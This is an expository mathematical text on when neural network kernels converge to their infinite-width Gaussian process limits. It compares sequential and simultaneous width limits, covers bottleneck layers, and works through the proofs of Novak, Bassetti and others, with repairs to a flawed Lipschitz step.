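Hanin arrives at the same split by looking at pairs of channels. If $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the terms in the average, all with the same distribution and the same covariance between any two, then

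$$\operatorname{Var}\bar X_n=\frac1n\operatorname{Var}X_1+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\operatorname{Cov}(X_1,X_2).$$

Two channels are independent given the layer below, so their covariance equals the variance of their shared conditional mean. For the weak law to apply, this covariance must go to zero as the width grows, and whether it does depends only on the lower layers.

For ReLU with one input, we can follow the inherited variance all the way up. Let $k=K^0(x,x)$. The conditional mean of $K^l$ is $K^{l-1}$ and its conditional variance is $5(K^{l-1})^2/n_l$, so every layer's kernel has mean $k$ and

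$$\mathbb E\big[(K^l)^2\mid K^{l-1}\big]=\Big(1+\frac5{n_l}\Big)(K^{l-1})^2.$$

Taking expectations and repeating the step from the first hidden layer to the last gives $\mathbb E[(K^L)^2]=k^2\prod_l(1+5/n_l)$. The relative variance of the last kernel is therefore

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}K^L}{k^2}=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac5{n_l}\Big)-1.$$

| Hidden widths | Relative variance of $K^L$ | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
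|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0.015 | 12% |
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 10% |
| 1,000,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 | 0.005 | 7% |
| 10, 1,000,000, 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 71% |

In the second row, the last layer has a million units, and its kernel is typically within about 0.2 per cent of its conditional limit. But that limit has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, because the other two layers still have 1,000 units each. In the last row, one layer of 10 units leaves a relative variance of one half, however wide the other two become.

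The unconditional limit can hold even without the finite variances that the calculation needs. For example, $\phi(x)=e^x$ satisfies the conditions that Novak and colleagues impose. Without biases, the expected value of $K^2(x,x)$ given $K^1$ is $e^{2\sigma_w^2K^1(x,x)}$, where $K^1(x,x)$ is an average of exponentials of Gaussians. The exponential of such an average has an infinite mean, so $K^2(x,x)$ does too at every finite width, but it still converges in probability. A general proof therefore has to control probabilities rather than variances.

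### Sequential and simultaneous limits

Let $F(n_1,\dots,n_L)$ be any quantity that depends on the hidden widths, such as the probability that $K^L$ misses $K^L_\infty$ by more than $\varepsilon$. Its sequential limit is

$$\lim_{n_L\to\infty}\cdots\lim_{n_2\to\infty}\,\lim_{n_1\to\infty}F(n_1,\dots,n_L),$$

where the first hidden layer goes to infinity with all the others held fixed, then the second does, and so on up the network. The simultaneous limit is $c$ if for every $\eta>0$ there is a number $N$ such that $|F-c|<\eta$ whenever every hidden width is at least $N$.

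Matthews and colleagues describe joint growth with width functions, where $n_l(t)$ is the width of layer $l$ in the $t$-th network of a sequence, and take the limit $t\to\infty$. Their theorem covers all strictly increasing width functions, even if the layers grow at very different rates, as with $n_l(t)=t^l$. Novak and colleagues require only that the smallest width grows without bound, $\min_l n_l(t)\to\infty$. Bassetti and colleagues assume proportional growth, $n_l(t)/t\to\alpha_l$ with $0<\alpha_l<\infty$, which excludes a pair of layers with widths $t$ and $t^2$.

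The first two conditions differ less than they appear to, because convergence along all strictly increasing width functions implies convergence along any sequence of networks whose smallest width goes to infinity. Suppose convergence failed for one such sequence. Then infinitely many of its networks would stay at least some fixed distance from the limit. Since every width goes to infinity, we could choose a subsequence of those networks in which every width strictly increases, and convergence would fail there too, contradicting the assumption.

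Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke (2024) name these types of limit in *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning*. A statement holds strongly if it holds for every choice of strictly increasing width functions, and weakly if it holds for at least one, which in practice means a sequential limit. They classify the theorem of Matthews and colleagues as strong, and the original convergence theorem for the neural tangent kernel, which describes how gradient descent changes a very wide network, as weak.

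Sequential and simultaneous limits can disagree even for simple functions. Consider

$$F(n,m)=\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If $n$ goes to infinity first, the value tends to 1 for every $m$, so the iterated limit is 1. If $m$ goes to infinity first, the iterated limit is 0. The value is always $1/2$ when $n=m$, and there is no simultaneous limit.

Agreement between the two iterated limits would not be enough to establish a joint limit either. The function $nm^2/(n^2+m^4)$ tends to 0 when the limits are taken one at a time, in both orders, and also when $n$ and $m$ grow in proportion. But it equals $1/2$ whenever $n=m^2$, however large $m$ is.

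Uniformity is what repairs this. Suppose that $F(n,m)\to g(m)$ as $n\to\infty$, and that $g(m)\to c$ as $m\to\infty$. Then

$$|F(n,m)-c|\le\sup_{m'}|F(n,m')-g(m')|+|g(m)-c|.$$

If the supremum over $m$ of the distance from the first limit goes to zero as $n$ grows, the first limit is uniform in $m$, and the simultaneous limit exists and equals $c$. For $n/(n+m)$, this distance is $m/(n+m)$. It goes to zero for each fixed $m$, but its supremum over $m$ is 1 for every $n$, because $m$ can be arbitrarily larger than $n$.

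In a network, the conditional limit has the same weakness. It holds for each fixed value of $K^{l-1}$, but how wide layer $l$ must be can depend on that value, and the value keeps changing as the lower layers widen. Novak and colleagues therefore require a uniform weak law. For every $R\ge1$ and $\varepsilon>0$ there must be a sequence $\rho_n\to0$ that bounds the probability of an error above $\varepsilon$ for all covariance matrices whose diagonal entries lie between $1/R$ and $R$. On the diagonal entries of a ReLU kernel, Chebyshev's inequality supplies

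$$\rho_n=\frac{5R^2}{4n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The restriction to a bounded range is needed because, at any fixed width, a large enough pre-activation variance makes an error of $\varepsilon$ likely. The kernel from the layer below stays in a suitable range with probability close to one, and in that range $\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A$ turns small errors in the kernel into small errors in the layer above. Induction over the layers can therefore extend the one-layer limit to the whole network.

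### What the sequential argument proves

Novak and colleagues present a sequential argument alongside their simultaneous one and acknowledge its limits. At each step, they assume that the channels of one layer are already independent Gaussians with the limiting covariance. They feed $n$ of these channels into the next layer, let $n\to\infty$, and apply the central limit theorem. Then they replace the resulting pre-activations with fresh Gaussian variables and move up a layer. From the second step on, the argument describes a network whose lower layers are already infinitely wide, which cannot be built.

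By their own account, this gives intuition for the limiting covariance but does not guarantee that large, finite networks converge to the Gaussian process. Each step yields only convergence in distribution, which does not guarantee that the limiting Gaussian variables exist on the same probability space as the network's weights, so the construction has to add them explicitly. Matthews and colleagues also point out that a layer's inputs are only approximately Gaussian while the layers below are finite, and that the rate at which they become Gaussian might affect the distributions higher up.

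Hanin calls the sequential limit "somewhat unnatural" and objects that it does not help with finite-width corrections. It does not help because, by the time layer $l$ grows, the conditional covariance from the layers below has already converged to its mean, so the inherited term in the total-variance formula is zero. With three ReLU layers of 1,000 units each, treating the lower two as infinite gives a relative variance of 0.005 for the last kernel instead of 0.015.

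In its favour, the sequential argument gives the same Gaussian process as the simultaneous one, and it asks for less. The second moment of $\phi$ must stay bounded over each range of variances, with no condition on its derivative. Above the first layer, the weights need only be independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and finite variance, whereas the simultaneous proof of Novak and colleagues assumes Gaussian weights throughout. The argument also extends easily to max pooling, and to dropout, which switches off random units. *Deep Stable neural networks* (2021) points to the difference in the mathematics required. With sequential growth, the ordinary central limit theorem for independent terms is enough, while joint growth is a non-standard problem that Matthews and colleagues had to solve with a different central limit theorem. (For heavy-tailed weights, the order of limits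 needs separate care.)

The argument also implies slightly more about finite networks than Novak and colleagues allow, at least when $\phi$ is continuous. If the upper widths are fixed and $n_1$ grows, the output's distribution converges to that of a network with an infinitely wide first layer, because the output is a continuous function of the first layer's pre-activations. Repeating this up the network shows that finite networks have the right iterated limit, so they must also converge along some width functions. We can construct such functions by setting $n_L=t$, choosing $n_{L-1}$ large enough for that value, and continuing down to the first layer, which will need the largest width. But the argument doesn't establish how large each width must be, and a network with equal widths may never meet the requirement.

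### Which layers must widen, and how fast

For ReLU with one input, the product formula settles the matter without any exchange of limits. If $m$ is the smallest hidden width, then

$$\frac5m\le r\le\Big(1+\frac5m\Big)^L-1.$$

At fixed depth, both sides go to zero exactly when $m\to\infty$. Chebyshev's inequality then gives the unconditional limit. For the inequality to guarantee an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability, three layers of equal width need about 30,000 units each, while a single layer needs 10,000.

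For the kernels to converge to their limits, the width of every hidden layer must tend to infinity. If a layer has at most $B$ units in infinitely many networks of the sequence, then in each of those networks all its units are inactive with probability at least $2^{-B}$. When that happens, the kernel of every later layer is zero, far from its limit $k$. With some nonlinearities, this problem does not appear when there is only one input. For example, if $\phi$ returns the sign of its argument, $K^l(x,x)$ equals 1 at every width, and only the entries for pairs of different inputs are random.

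"Simultaneous" therefore means only that every hidden width eventually exceeds any given number. The layers can grow at any relative speeds as long as the depth is fixed. If the depth also grows, many small terms $5/n_l$ can have a large sum. The input and output dimensions can stay fixed. An input with two coordinates is not a bottleneck in this sense, because $K^0$ is not random.

The relative speeds at which the layers widen affect how close a particular network is to the limit. Suppose two hidden layers have widths $t$ and $t^2$, and a third has width $\ln t$, rounded up. The kernel converges as $t$ grows, but when $t$ is one billion, the third layer has only 21 units and the relative variance is still about 0.24.

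Matthews and colleagues tested networks of several shapes by passing ten random four-dimensional inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and comparing the outputs with 2,000 samples from the limiting Gaussian process. They measured the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, across a class of smooth functions. With three hidden layers, for example, the widths were 50, 50, 50, or 50, 100, 150, or 150, 100, 50, and then multiples of these. All three shapes approached the Gaussian process. The equal-width networks did so most slowly, as one would expect, since they have fewer units. The paper's sentence comparing the other two shapes refers to the one with increasing widths both times, so it is unclear from that sentence which was faster.

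The inherited variance suggests an answer. The product formula does not depend on the order of the layers, but these networks had biases and smaller weights, with $\sigma_w^2=0.8$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.2$. The conditional mean of a ReLU kernel is then

$$\mathbb E\big[K^l\mid K^{l-1}\big]=\tfrac12\big(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2K^{l-1}\big)=0.1+0.4\,K^{l-1}.$$

A deviation in one layer shrinks to 0.4 of its size in the next, so its variance shrinks to 0.16. Near the fixed value $K=1/6$, and to first order in the inverse widths,

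$$r\approx\frac{5}{n_3}+0.16\,\frac{5}{n_2}+0.16^2\,\frac{5}{n_1}.$$

This gives 0.044 for widths 50, 100, 150, compared with 0.109 for the reverse order and 0.119 for equal widths. The network with its widest layer last should therefore be closest to the limit, because most of the remaining randomness comes from the last hidden layer. With weight variance 2/width and no biases, however, deviations pass to later layers at full size on average, so a narrow first layer moves the network as far from the limit as a narrow last one.

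### Keeping one layer narrow

The clearest way to test whether every layer has to widen is to keep one at a fixed width. Many practical networks include a narrow layer by design, such as autoencoders, which compress their input through one and then try to reconstruct it. In *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) studied networks in which some hidden layers, called bottlenecks, keep a fixed width while all the others grow. The limit is a deep Gaussian process, a composition in which the random output of one Gaussian process becomes the input of the next. It is generally not a Gaussian process itself.

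Proving the result takes more than a Gaussian process limit for each stretch of wide layers between bottlenecks. The stretch above a bottleneck receives a random input whose distribution changes as the layers below it widen, so convergence at each fixed input is not enough. Agrawal and colleagues therefore proved that the upper stretch converges uniformly over bounded sets of inputs. The kernel limits likewise had to be uniform before they could be used inside a network.

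For ReLU with one input and no biases, the limit is explicit. Each layer multiplies the kernel by an independent random factor, and the factor for a wide layer tends to 1. If one layer keeps $H$ units, then

$$K^L\to k\cdot\frac2H\chi^2_N,\qquad N\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(H,\tfrac12),$$

in distribution. Given $K^L$, each output is Gaussian with variance $2K^L$. Since $K^L$ remains random, the output is a Gaussian mixture. Its kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance, is $3(1+r)$. With $H=10$ this is 4.5, where a Gaussian has 3, and the output is exactly zero about once in a thousand draws.

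The components of the output also stay dependent, because they all share one draw of $K^L$. The calculation for the squares of two outputs goes through as it did for a single hidden layer, with the relative variance $r$ of the last kernel in place of $5/n$:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(z_1^2,z_2^2)=\frac{r}{2+3r}.$$

With one bottleneck, $r=5/H$, and the formula of Agrawal and colleagues gives the same value in this case. This is exactly the correlation in a network with a single hidden layer of $H$ units, so infinitely wide layers above and below the bottleneck do not reduce it, however many there are.

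Agrawal and colleagues used simulations to check their general formula, which allows for biases and two inputs. They simulated bottlenecks of 1 to 10 units with one infinitely wide layer on each side, running ten sets of a million samples at each width. Every prediction lay within one standard error of the average estimate. Biases weaken the correlation because each later layer adds bias variance that does not depend on the bottleneck. With biases and weight variances up to 2/width, the correlation approaches zero as more wide layers follow the bottleneck. Above 2/width, some correlation remains at infinite depth unless the two inputs' pre-activations at the bottleneck are uncorrelated.

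They found the case of several bottlenecks intractable in theory, so they turned to simulation again, using networks with 11 hidden layers and up to three evenly spaced bottlenecks. When each bottleneck had two or more units, the correlation increased with the number of bottlenecks. The simpler case with one input and no biases has a formula, in which $b$ bottlenecks of width $H$ give $r=(1+5/H)^b-1$. At $H=10$, the correlation rises from 0.14 with one bottleneck to 0.22 with two and 0.26 with three.

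A kernel that stays random can be useful. *Deep kernel processes* (2020) describes how finite bottlenecks between infinite layers restore some of the flexibility that a deterministic kernel rules out. Agrawal and colleagues tuned the variances for each architecture in a set of networks with one bottleneck, then measured how much probability the untrained networks assigned to three small datasets. On all three, a finite bottleneck did better than an infinite one. The best width was 8 units for the Iris flower measurements, 64 for Boston house prices and 1,024 for a synthetic dataset of two interlocked rings.

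They also proved that the network becomes an ordinary Gaussian process again if a single bottleneck widens to infinity after all the other layers are already infinitely wide. The bottleneck's units are then independent with a fixed covariance, so the weak law for one layer is enough.

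## The proof when all hidden layers widen together

If all the hidden layers widen at once, the kernel below a layer is always slightly off its limit, so the weak law has to hold for every kernel the layer is likely to receive. Novak and colleagues prove convergence by induction, from the inputs upwards. Their Theorem F.5 establishes the unconditional limit for any nonlinearity with three properties, and Theorem F.4 gives a simple condition that guarantees all three.

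### Three properties of the nonlinearity

For a $2\times2$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, define

$$T(\Sigma)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big],\qquad (u,u')\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma).$$

Every entry of $\mathcal C(K)$ is $T$ applied to two variances and one covariance from $K$. Say that a covariance matrix is in range $R$ if all its diagonal entries lie between $1/R$ and $R$. The three properties must hold for every $R\ge1$:

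1. The second moment $\mathbb E\,\phi(u)^2$ is bounded over all variances between $1/R$ and $R$.
2. $T$ is Lipschitz: there is a constant $\beta$ such that $|T(\Sigma)-T(\Sigma')|\le\beta\,\|\Sigma-\Sigma'\|$ for all $\Sigma,\Sigma'$ in range $R$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute entry.
3. The uniform weak law holds, with a bound $\rho_n(\varepsilon,R)\to0$ on the chance of an error above $\varepsilon$.

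Without the first property, the limiting kernel may be infinite. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *On the effect of the activation function on the distribution of hidden nodes*, give the example $\phi(x)=1/x$, with $\phi(0)=0$, whose second moment under a Gaussian input is infinite at every variance. They show that in a network of width $n$ without biases, each pre-activation in the second layer has a Cauchy distribution of scale $\sqrt n$, which grows without bound as the network widens. Poole and colleagues had earlier claimed that the limit holds for all nonlinearities.

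The second property keeps a small error in one layer's kernel from becoming a large one in the next. The third ensures that one width is enough for all the kernels a layer might receive.

### The induction step

Take a sequence of networks, numbered by $t$, whose smallest hidden width goes to infinity. The kernel $K^0$ is not random, so the induction starts with no error. Now suppose that $K^l\to K^l_\infty$ in probability, and fix an error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$ for the next layer. By the triangle inequality,

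$$\|K^{l+1}-K^{l+1}_\infty\|\le\underbrace{\|(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^l)-(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^l_\infty)\|}_{\text{inherited}}+\underbrace{\|K^{l+1}-(\mathcal C\circ\mathcal A)(K^l)\|}_{\text{fresh}}.$$

The inherited part depends only on the layers below, and the fresh part comes from the new layer's own weights. Keeping each below $\varepsilon/2$ is enough.

The constants have to be chosen in the right order. First comes an $R$ large enough that $\mathcal A(K^l_\infty)$ lies strictly inside the range. This fixes $\beta$. Then, if necessary, we reduce $\varepsilon$ until every covariance matrix within $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ of $\mathcal A(K^l_\infty)$ is in range too. Novak and colleagues divide $\delta$ into three equal shares:

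- The inherited part exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. The map $\mathcal A$ magnifies differences by at most $\sigma_w^2$ and $\mathcal C$ by at most $\beta$, so this requires $K^l$ to be more than $\varepsilon/(2\sigma_w^2\beta)$ from its limit. By the induction hypothesis, the chance of that is below $\delta/3$ for all large $t$.
- $\mathcal A(K^l)$ is out of range. This also requires $K^l$ to be more than $\varepsilon/(2\sigma_w^2\beta)$ from its limit, so its probability is again below $\delta/3$.
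- $\mathcal A(K^l)$ is in range, but the fresh part exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. For $P$ inputs of $d$ pixels the kernel has $(Pd)^2$ entries, so the probability is at most $(Pd)^2\rho_n(\varepsilon/2,R)$ with $n=n_{l+1}(t)$. It falls below $\delta/3$ once layer $l+1$ is wide enough.

In the third case, the bound is the same for every $K^l$ in range, so it still holds after averaging over the random $K^l$. The width that layer $l+1$ must reach depends on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, $R$ and the number of entries, but not on the width of layer $l$, so the layers can grow at any relative speeds.

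The first two shares of the failure probability cover the same bad event, so two shares are enough. For two ReLU layers with one input and $K^0=1$, suppose we want $K^2$ to be within 10 per cent of its limit with 95 per cent probability. If we use Chebyshev's inequality and split the 5 per cent failure probability into three shares, the first layer needs 120,000 units and the second about 132,000. With two shares, the numbers fall to 80,000 and about 88,000. Applying Chebyshev's inequality directly to the exact variance of $K^2$ requires only about 20,000 units in each layer. The induction needs more units because it adds the two errors as if both were at their worst together.

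Novak and colleagues borrowed ideas for this argument from Daniely, Frostig and Singer, who proved a version with explicit widths in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (2016). If each layer adds a new error of at most $e$ and multiplies earlier errors by at most $b$, the total error after $l$ layers is at most $e(1+b+\dots+b^{l-1})$. Daniely, Frostig and Singer show that $b$ is close to 1 for ReLU with the variances normalised to 1, so this bound is about $le$. The width they prove sufficient therefore grows as the square of the depth, whereas the exact variance for one input suggests that a width proportional to the depth is enough.

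The lower limit $1/R$ in the induction requires the limiting variances to be positive. To show that they are, Novak and colleagues cite a lemma of Long and Sedghi, which covers fully connected networks in which $\phi$ is not zero almost everywhere and $\sigma_w>0$. In a convolutional network without biases, the pre-activation variance is exactly zero where the filter sees only a blank patch of the image. The pre-activation there is zero at every width, so there is no error to control, but the proof has to treat such entries separately.

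The proof also needs $K^l_\infty$ to be positive semi-definite. Novak and colleagues infer this from $\mathbb E[K^l]\to K^l_\infty$, which fails in the earlier example $\phi(x)=e^x$, where $K^2$ has an infinite mean. Convergence in probability is enough, because the positive semi-definite matrices form a closed set, which contains any limit in probability of such matrices.

### A condition that is easy to check

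By Theorem F.4, $\phi$ has all three properties if it is absolutely continuous and $|\phi'(x)|\le ae^{b|x|}$ almost everywhere. Absolute continuity means $\phi$ is the integral of its derivative, so it can have kinks, as ReLU does, but no jumps. Integrating the bound on $\phi'$ gives a bound of the same form for $\phi$, with different constants. The single-layer estimate then bounds the fourth moment over each range. The second moment is therefore bounded too, which is the first property. Chebyshev's inequality, applied with the fourth moment, gives the third property, with $\rho_n(\varepsilon,R)$ equal to the largest fourth moment in the range divided by $n\varepsilon^2$.

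The Lipschitz property is harder, and the published proof contains an error. Novak and colleagues write the Gaussian pair as $(u,u')^\top=Mw$, where $w$ is a standard Gaussian vector and $M$ is the Cholesky factor of $\Sigma$, a lower triangular matrix with $MM^\top=\Sigma$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{\Sigma_{11}}&0\\[2pt] \Sigma_{12}/\sqrt{\Sigma_{11}}&\sqrt{\Sigma_{22}-\Sigma_{12}^2/\Sigma_{11}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

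The proof correctly bounds the change in $T$ by a constant times $\|M-M'\|$. Equation 97 then bounds $\|M-M'\|$ by a constant times $\|\Sigma-\Sigma'\|$, but no such constant exists. With unit variances and correlation $\rho$, the lower right entry of $M$ is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\rho$ falls from 1 to 0.9999, the covariance changes by 0.0001, but this entry rises from 0 to 0.014, 141 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the second correlation approaches 1.

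### Repairing the Lipschitz step

The conclusion is still true. Instead of factoring $\Sigma$, we can describe it by the standard deviations $s$ and $s'$ and the correlation $\rho$:

$$T(\Sigma)=F(s,s',\rho)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(sg)\,\phi(s'g')\big],$$

where $g$ and $g'$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $\rho$. It is then enough to change one of the three numbers at a time.

For the correlation, the useful tool is the Hermite expansion. The normalised Hermite polynomials $h_0,h_1,\dots$ satisfy $\mathbb E[h_m(g)h_n(g')]=\rho^n$ if $m=n$ and zero otherwise. If $\phi(sg)$ has coefficients $a_n$ and $\phi(s'g')$ has coefficients $a'_n$, then

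$$F(s,s',\rho)=\sum_{n\ge0}a_na'_n\rho^n,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial\rho}=ss'\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(sg)\,\phi'(s'g')\big].$$

Differentiating term by term gives the second formula, since $h_n'=\sqrt n\,h_{n-1}$. Daniely and colleagues state the rule for $s=s'=1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the derivative is at most $R$ times the largest value of $\mathbb E\,\phi'(u)^2$ in the range. This bound does not depend on $\rho$, because $g$ and $g'$ are each standard Gaussian whatever their correlation, so it still holds at $\rho=1$.

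For a change in $s$ from $s_0$ to $s_1$, absolute continuity gives

$$F(s_1,s',\rho)-F(s_0,s',\rho)=\int_{s_0}^{s_1}\mathbb E\big[g\,\phi'(sg)\,\phi(s'g')\big]\,ds.$$

Cauchy–Schwarz also bounds this expectation uniformly in $\rho$, and the same argument works for $s'$. The quantities $s=\sqrt{\Sigma_{11}}$, $s'=\sqrt{\Sigma_{22}}$ and $\rho=\Sigma_{12}/(ss')$ are Lipschitz functions of the entries of $\Sigma$ as long as both variances stay between $1/R$ and $R$. Therefore $T$ is Lipschitz on the whole range, and Theorem F.4 holds.

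For ReLU with unit variances, $\partial F/\partial\rho$ is the probability that both pre-activations are positive, which is at most one half. The drop in correlation from 1 to 0.9999 changes $T$ by 0.00005 but changes the Cholesky factor by 0.014.

This argument requires $\phi$ to be absolutely continuous. Part 2 of Lemma F.7, where Novak and colleagues prove the Lipschitz property, assumes only that $\phi'$ exists almost everywhere and is exponentially bounded. A step function meets those conditions, since its derivative is zero except at the jump. But a step function is not the integral of its derivative, and its $T$ is not Lipschitz. Theorem F.4 does assume absolute continuity, so the slip is only in the wording of the lemma.

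### A shorter proof

Bassetti and colleagues prove the same limit without any Lipschitz estimate. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes Gaussian weights and a continuous nonlinearity that grows no faster than $A\exp(B|x|^r)$ for some $r<2$. The theorem follows from two lemmas.

Lemma 5.1 is the weak law for nonrandom covariances $Q_n\to Q$, familiar from the single-layer case. For the proof, write the $i$-th channel as $\sqrt{Q_n}\,Z_i$, where $\sqrt{Q_n}$ is the positive semi-definite square root and the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors, the same ones for every $n$. Let $G(u)=\phi(u)\phi(u)^\top$. The average of $G(\sqrt Q\,Z_i)$ over $n$ channels converges to its mean by the ordinary law of large numbers. Replacing $Q$ by $Q_n$ changes this average by an amount whose expected size is at most

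$$\mathbb E\,\big\|G(\sqrt{Q_n}\,Z)-G(\sqrt Q\,Z)\big\|.$$

The difference inside the expectation goes to zero for every value of $Z$ because $G$ and the matrix square root are continuous. The growth condition gives a single bound of the form $A'\exp(B'\|Z\|^r)$ that holds for all $n$ and has a finite mean because $r<2$. The expectation therefore goes to zero by the dominated convergence theorem. The argument relies on the two bounds in their Lemma 4.4, which are printed in the wrong order. The matrix square root changes steeply near singular matrices, as the Cholesky factor does, but this does not affect the proof, which needs only continuity.

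Bassetti and colleagues then use Lemma 5.2 to replace the nonrandom sequence $Q_n$ with the random kernel of the layer below. Suppose that $X_n\to x_0$ in probability, and that for every nonrandom sequence $x_n\to x_0$, the distribution of $Y_n$ given $X_n=x_n$ concentrates at the same point $y_0$. Then $Y_n\to y_0$ in probability.

To prove it, take a bounded continuous function $f$ and let $g_n(x)=\mathbb E[f(Y_n)\mid X_n=x]$. Any subsequence of the $X_n$ has a further subsequence that converges to $x_0$ with probability one. Along it, almost every outcome gives an ordinary sequence of points converging to $x_0$, so $g_n(X_n)\to f(y_0)$ by assumption. Since $f$ is bounded, dominated convergence gives $\mathbb E f(Y_n)\to f(y_0)$ along the further subsequence. Every subsequence has such a further subsequence, so $\mathbb E f(Y_n)\to f(y_0)$ along the full sequence. This holds for every such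 $f$, so $Y_n$ converges in distribution to the constant $y_0$, and therefore also in probability.

With $X_n$ as the kernel of one layer and $Y_n$ as the kernel of the next, the two lemmas give the induction step. The argument still uses uniformity, because requiring convergence along every sequence $x_n\to x_0$ is equivalent to requiring that, for any tolerance, one width is enough for all $x$ in some small neighbourhood of $x_0$. If no neighbourhood worked, we could pick a point where the condition fails from each of a shrinking series of neighbourhoods, and convergence would fail along the sequence of these points. Bassetti and colleagues need this uniform control of the lower kernel only near the limit, while Novak and colleagues require it over every range $R$.

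| | Novak and colleagues | Bassetti and colleagues | Long and Sedghi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity of $\phi$ | Absolutely continuous | Continuous | Measurable, bounded on finite intervals |
| Growth | $\lvert\phi'(x)\rvert\le ae^{b\lvert x\rvert}$ | $\lvert\phi(x)\rvert\le A\exp(B\lvert x\rvert^r)$, $r<2$ | $\lvert\phi(x)\rvert\le\exp(o(x^2))$ |
| Inputs | Any finite number | Any finite number | One |
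| Hidden widths | Smallest goes to infinity | Proportional | Equal |
| Explicit error bound | Yes | No | No |

The first condition on $\phi$ implies the second, and the second implies the third. For example, $\exp(|x|^{1.5})$ satisfies the condition of Bassetti and colleagues but grows too fast for Theorem F.4. They assume proportional widths, but their proof of Theorem 3.1 uses only that every width goes to infinity. They do need the proportions for their large deviation results. The shorter proof gives no rate, because dominated convergence doesn't show how wide the layers must be.

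Bassetti and colleagues describe their argument as a streamlined alternative to the Tensor Programs framework. Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs I* (2019) derives such limits from a "master theorem" about a class of network computations, an approach that requires more technical setup.

### A nonlinearity with a jump

Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 for $x>0$ and 0 otherwise. With one input, the kernel is just the fraction of active units. With two, its expected off-diagonal entry is the probability that both pre-activations are positive:

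$$T=\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

With orthogonal inputs and no biases, the limiting off-diagonal entries are $1/4$, $1/3$ and about 0.37 in the first three layers, while the diagonal entries are always $1/2$.

This arcsine law is continuous, but its slope, $1/(2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2})$, is infinite at $\rho=\pm1$. Reducing the correlation from 1 to 0.9999 lowers $T$ by 0.00225, 45 times the change for ReLU. The second property therefore fails at every $R$, so Theorem F.5 does not apply. The theorem of Bassetti and colleagues does not apply either, because it assumes a continuous nonlinearity.

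The limit still holds, and a small change to either proof shows it. In the induction of Novak and colleagues, the Lipschitz constant only determines how close $K^l$ must be to its limit. The covariance matrices in range $R$ form a closed and bounded set, so $T$, being continuous, is uniformly continuous there. We can therefore replace $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ with some $\eta$ such that changing $\Sigma$ by at most $\eta$ changes $T$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. In the proof of Bassetti and colleagues, $G(\sqrt{Q_n}\,Z)$ still converges to $G(\sqrt Q\,Z)$ unless a limiting pre-activation is exactly at the jump, which has probability zero if its variance is positive.

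The infinite slope does not even slow the convergence in a fully connected network with fixed inputs. If two inputs always activate the same units, as $x$ and $2x$ do without biases, their kernel entries agree at every width. Otherwise, their limiting correlation is below 1 in every layer above the first, where the slope is finite. (In the first layer there is no inherited error to magnify.)

Long and Sedghi cover the step function for a single input by comparing Gaussian distributions instead of values of $\phi$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. For two centred Gaussians on the line, it is at most a constant times the relative difference between their standard deviations. The smoothness comes from the Gaussian density, so $\phi$ can be very rough. The method does not extend directly to pairs of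 inputs. A Gaussian pair with correlation 1 lies on a line, and one with correlation 0.9999 almost surely lies off that line, so their total variation distance is 1 even though their covariances are nearly equal.

### A kernel with an infinite mean

The other hard case is $\phi(x)=\exp(cx^2)$ with $c>0$. All the theorems above exclude it, because its second and fourth moments are finite only for variances below $1/(4c)$ and $1/(8c)$. (Long and Sedghi use the same function to show that their growth condition is nearly sharp, though they place the boundary at $1/(4c^2)$ because of an algebra slip.)

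Take $c=0.1$, one input with $K^0(x,x)=1$, weight variance $0.5/\text{width}$ and no biases. The limiting kernels follow the recursion

$$K^{l+1}_\infty=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.2\,K^l_\infty}},$$

which gives 1.118, 1.135 and 1.137 and then settles at about 1.138. The limiting pre-activation variances are half of these values, well below $1/(8c)=1.25$.

At finite width, $K^1$ is an average of $n_1$ terms of the form $\exp(0.2u^2)$. These terms are unbounded, so $K^1$ is at least 5 with positive probability. When this happens, the next pre-activations have a variance of at least 2.5, and the conditional mean of $K^2$ is infinite. The unconditional mean of $K^2$ is therefore infinite, however wide the layers are.

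In practice, nobody would ever see this. With 100 units in each layer, the chance of $K^1\ge5$ is roughly one in a trillion, because a single channel would have to contribute almost the whole excess. In a typical draw, $K^2$ is within about 0.02 of 1.135. The induction ignores the rare draws by including them in the small probability that $K^l$ is far from its limit. Near the limit the fourth moment, $1/\sqrt{1-8cq}$ at variance $q$, is bounded, so Chebyshev's inequality gives a uniform weak law. The covariance map is also smooth there, with

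$$T(\Sigma)=\det(I-2c\,\Sigma)^{-1/2}.$$

The proof of Theorem F.5 still works if we replace the ranges $R$ with a small neighbourhood of $\mathcal A(K^l_\infty)$, so $K^2\to K^2_\infty$ in probability.

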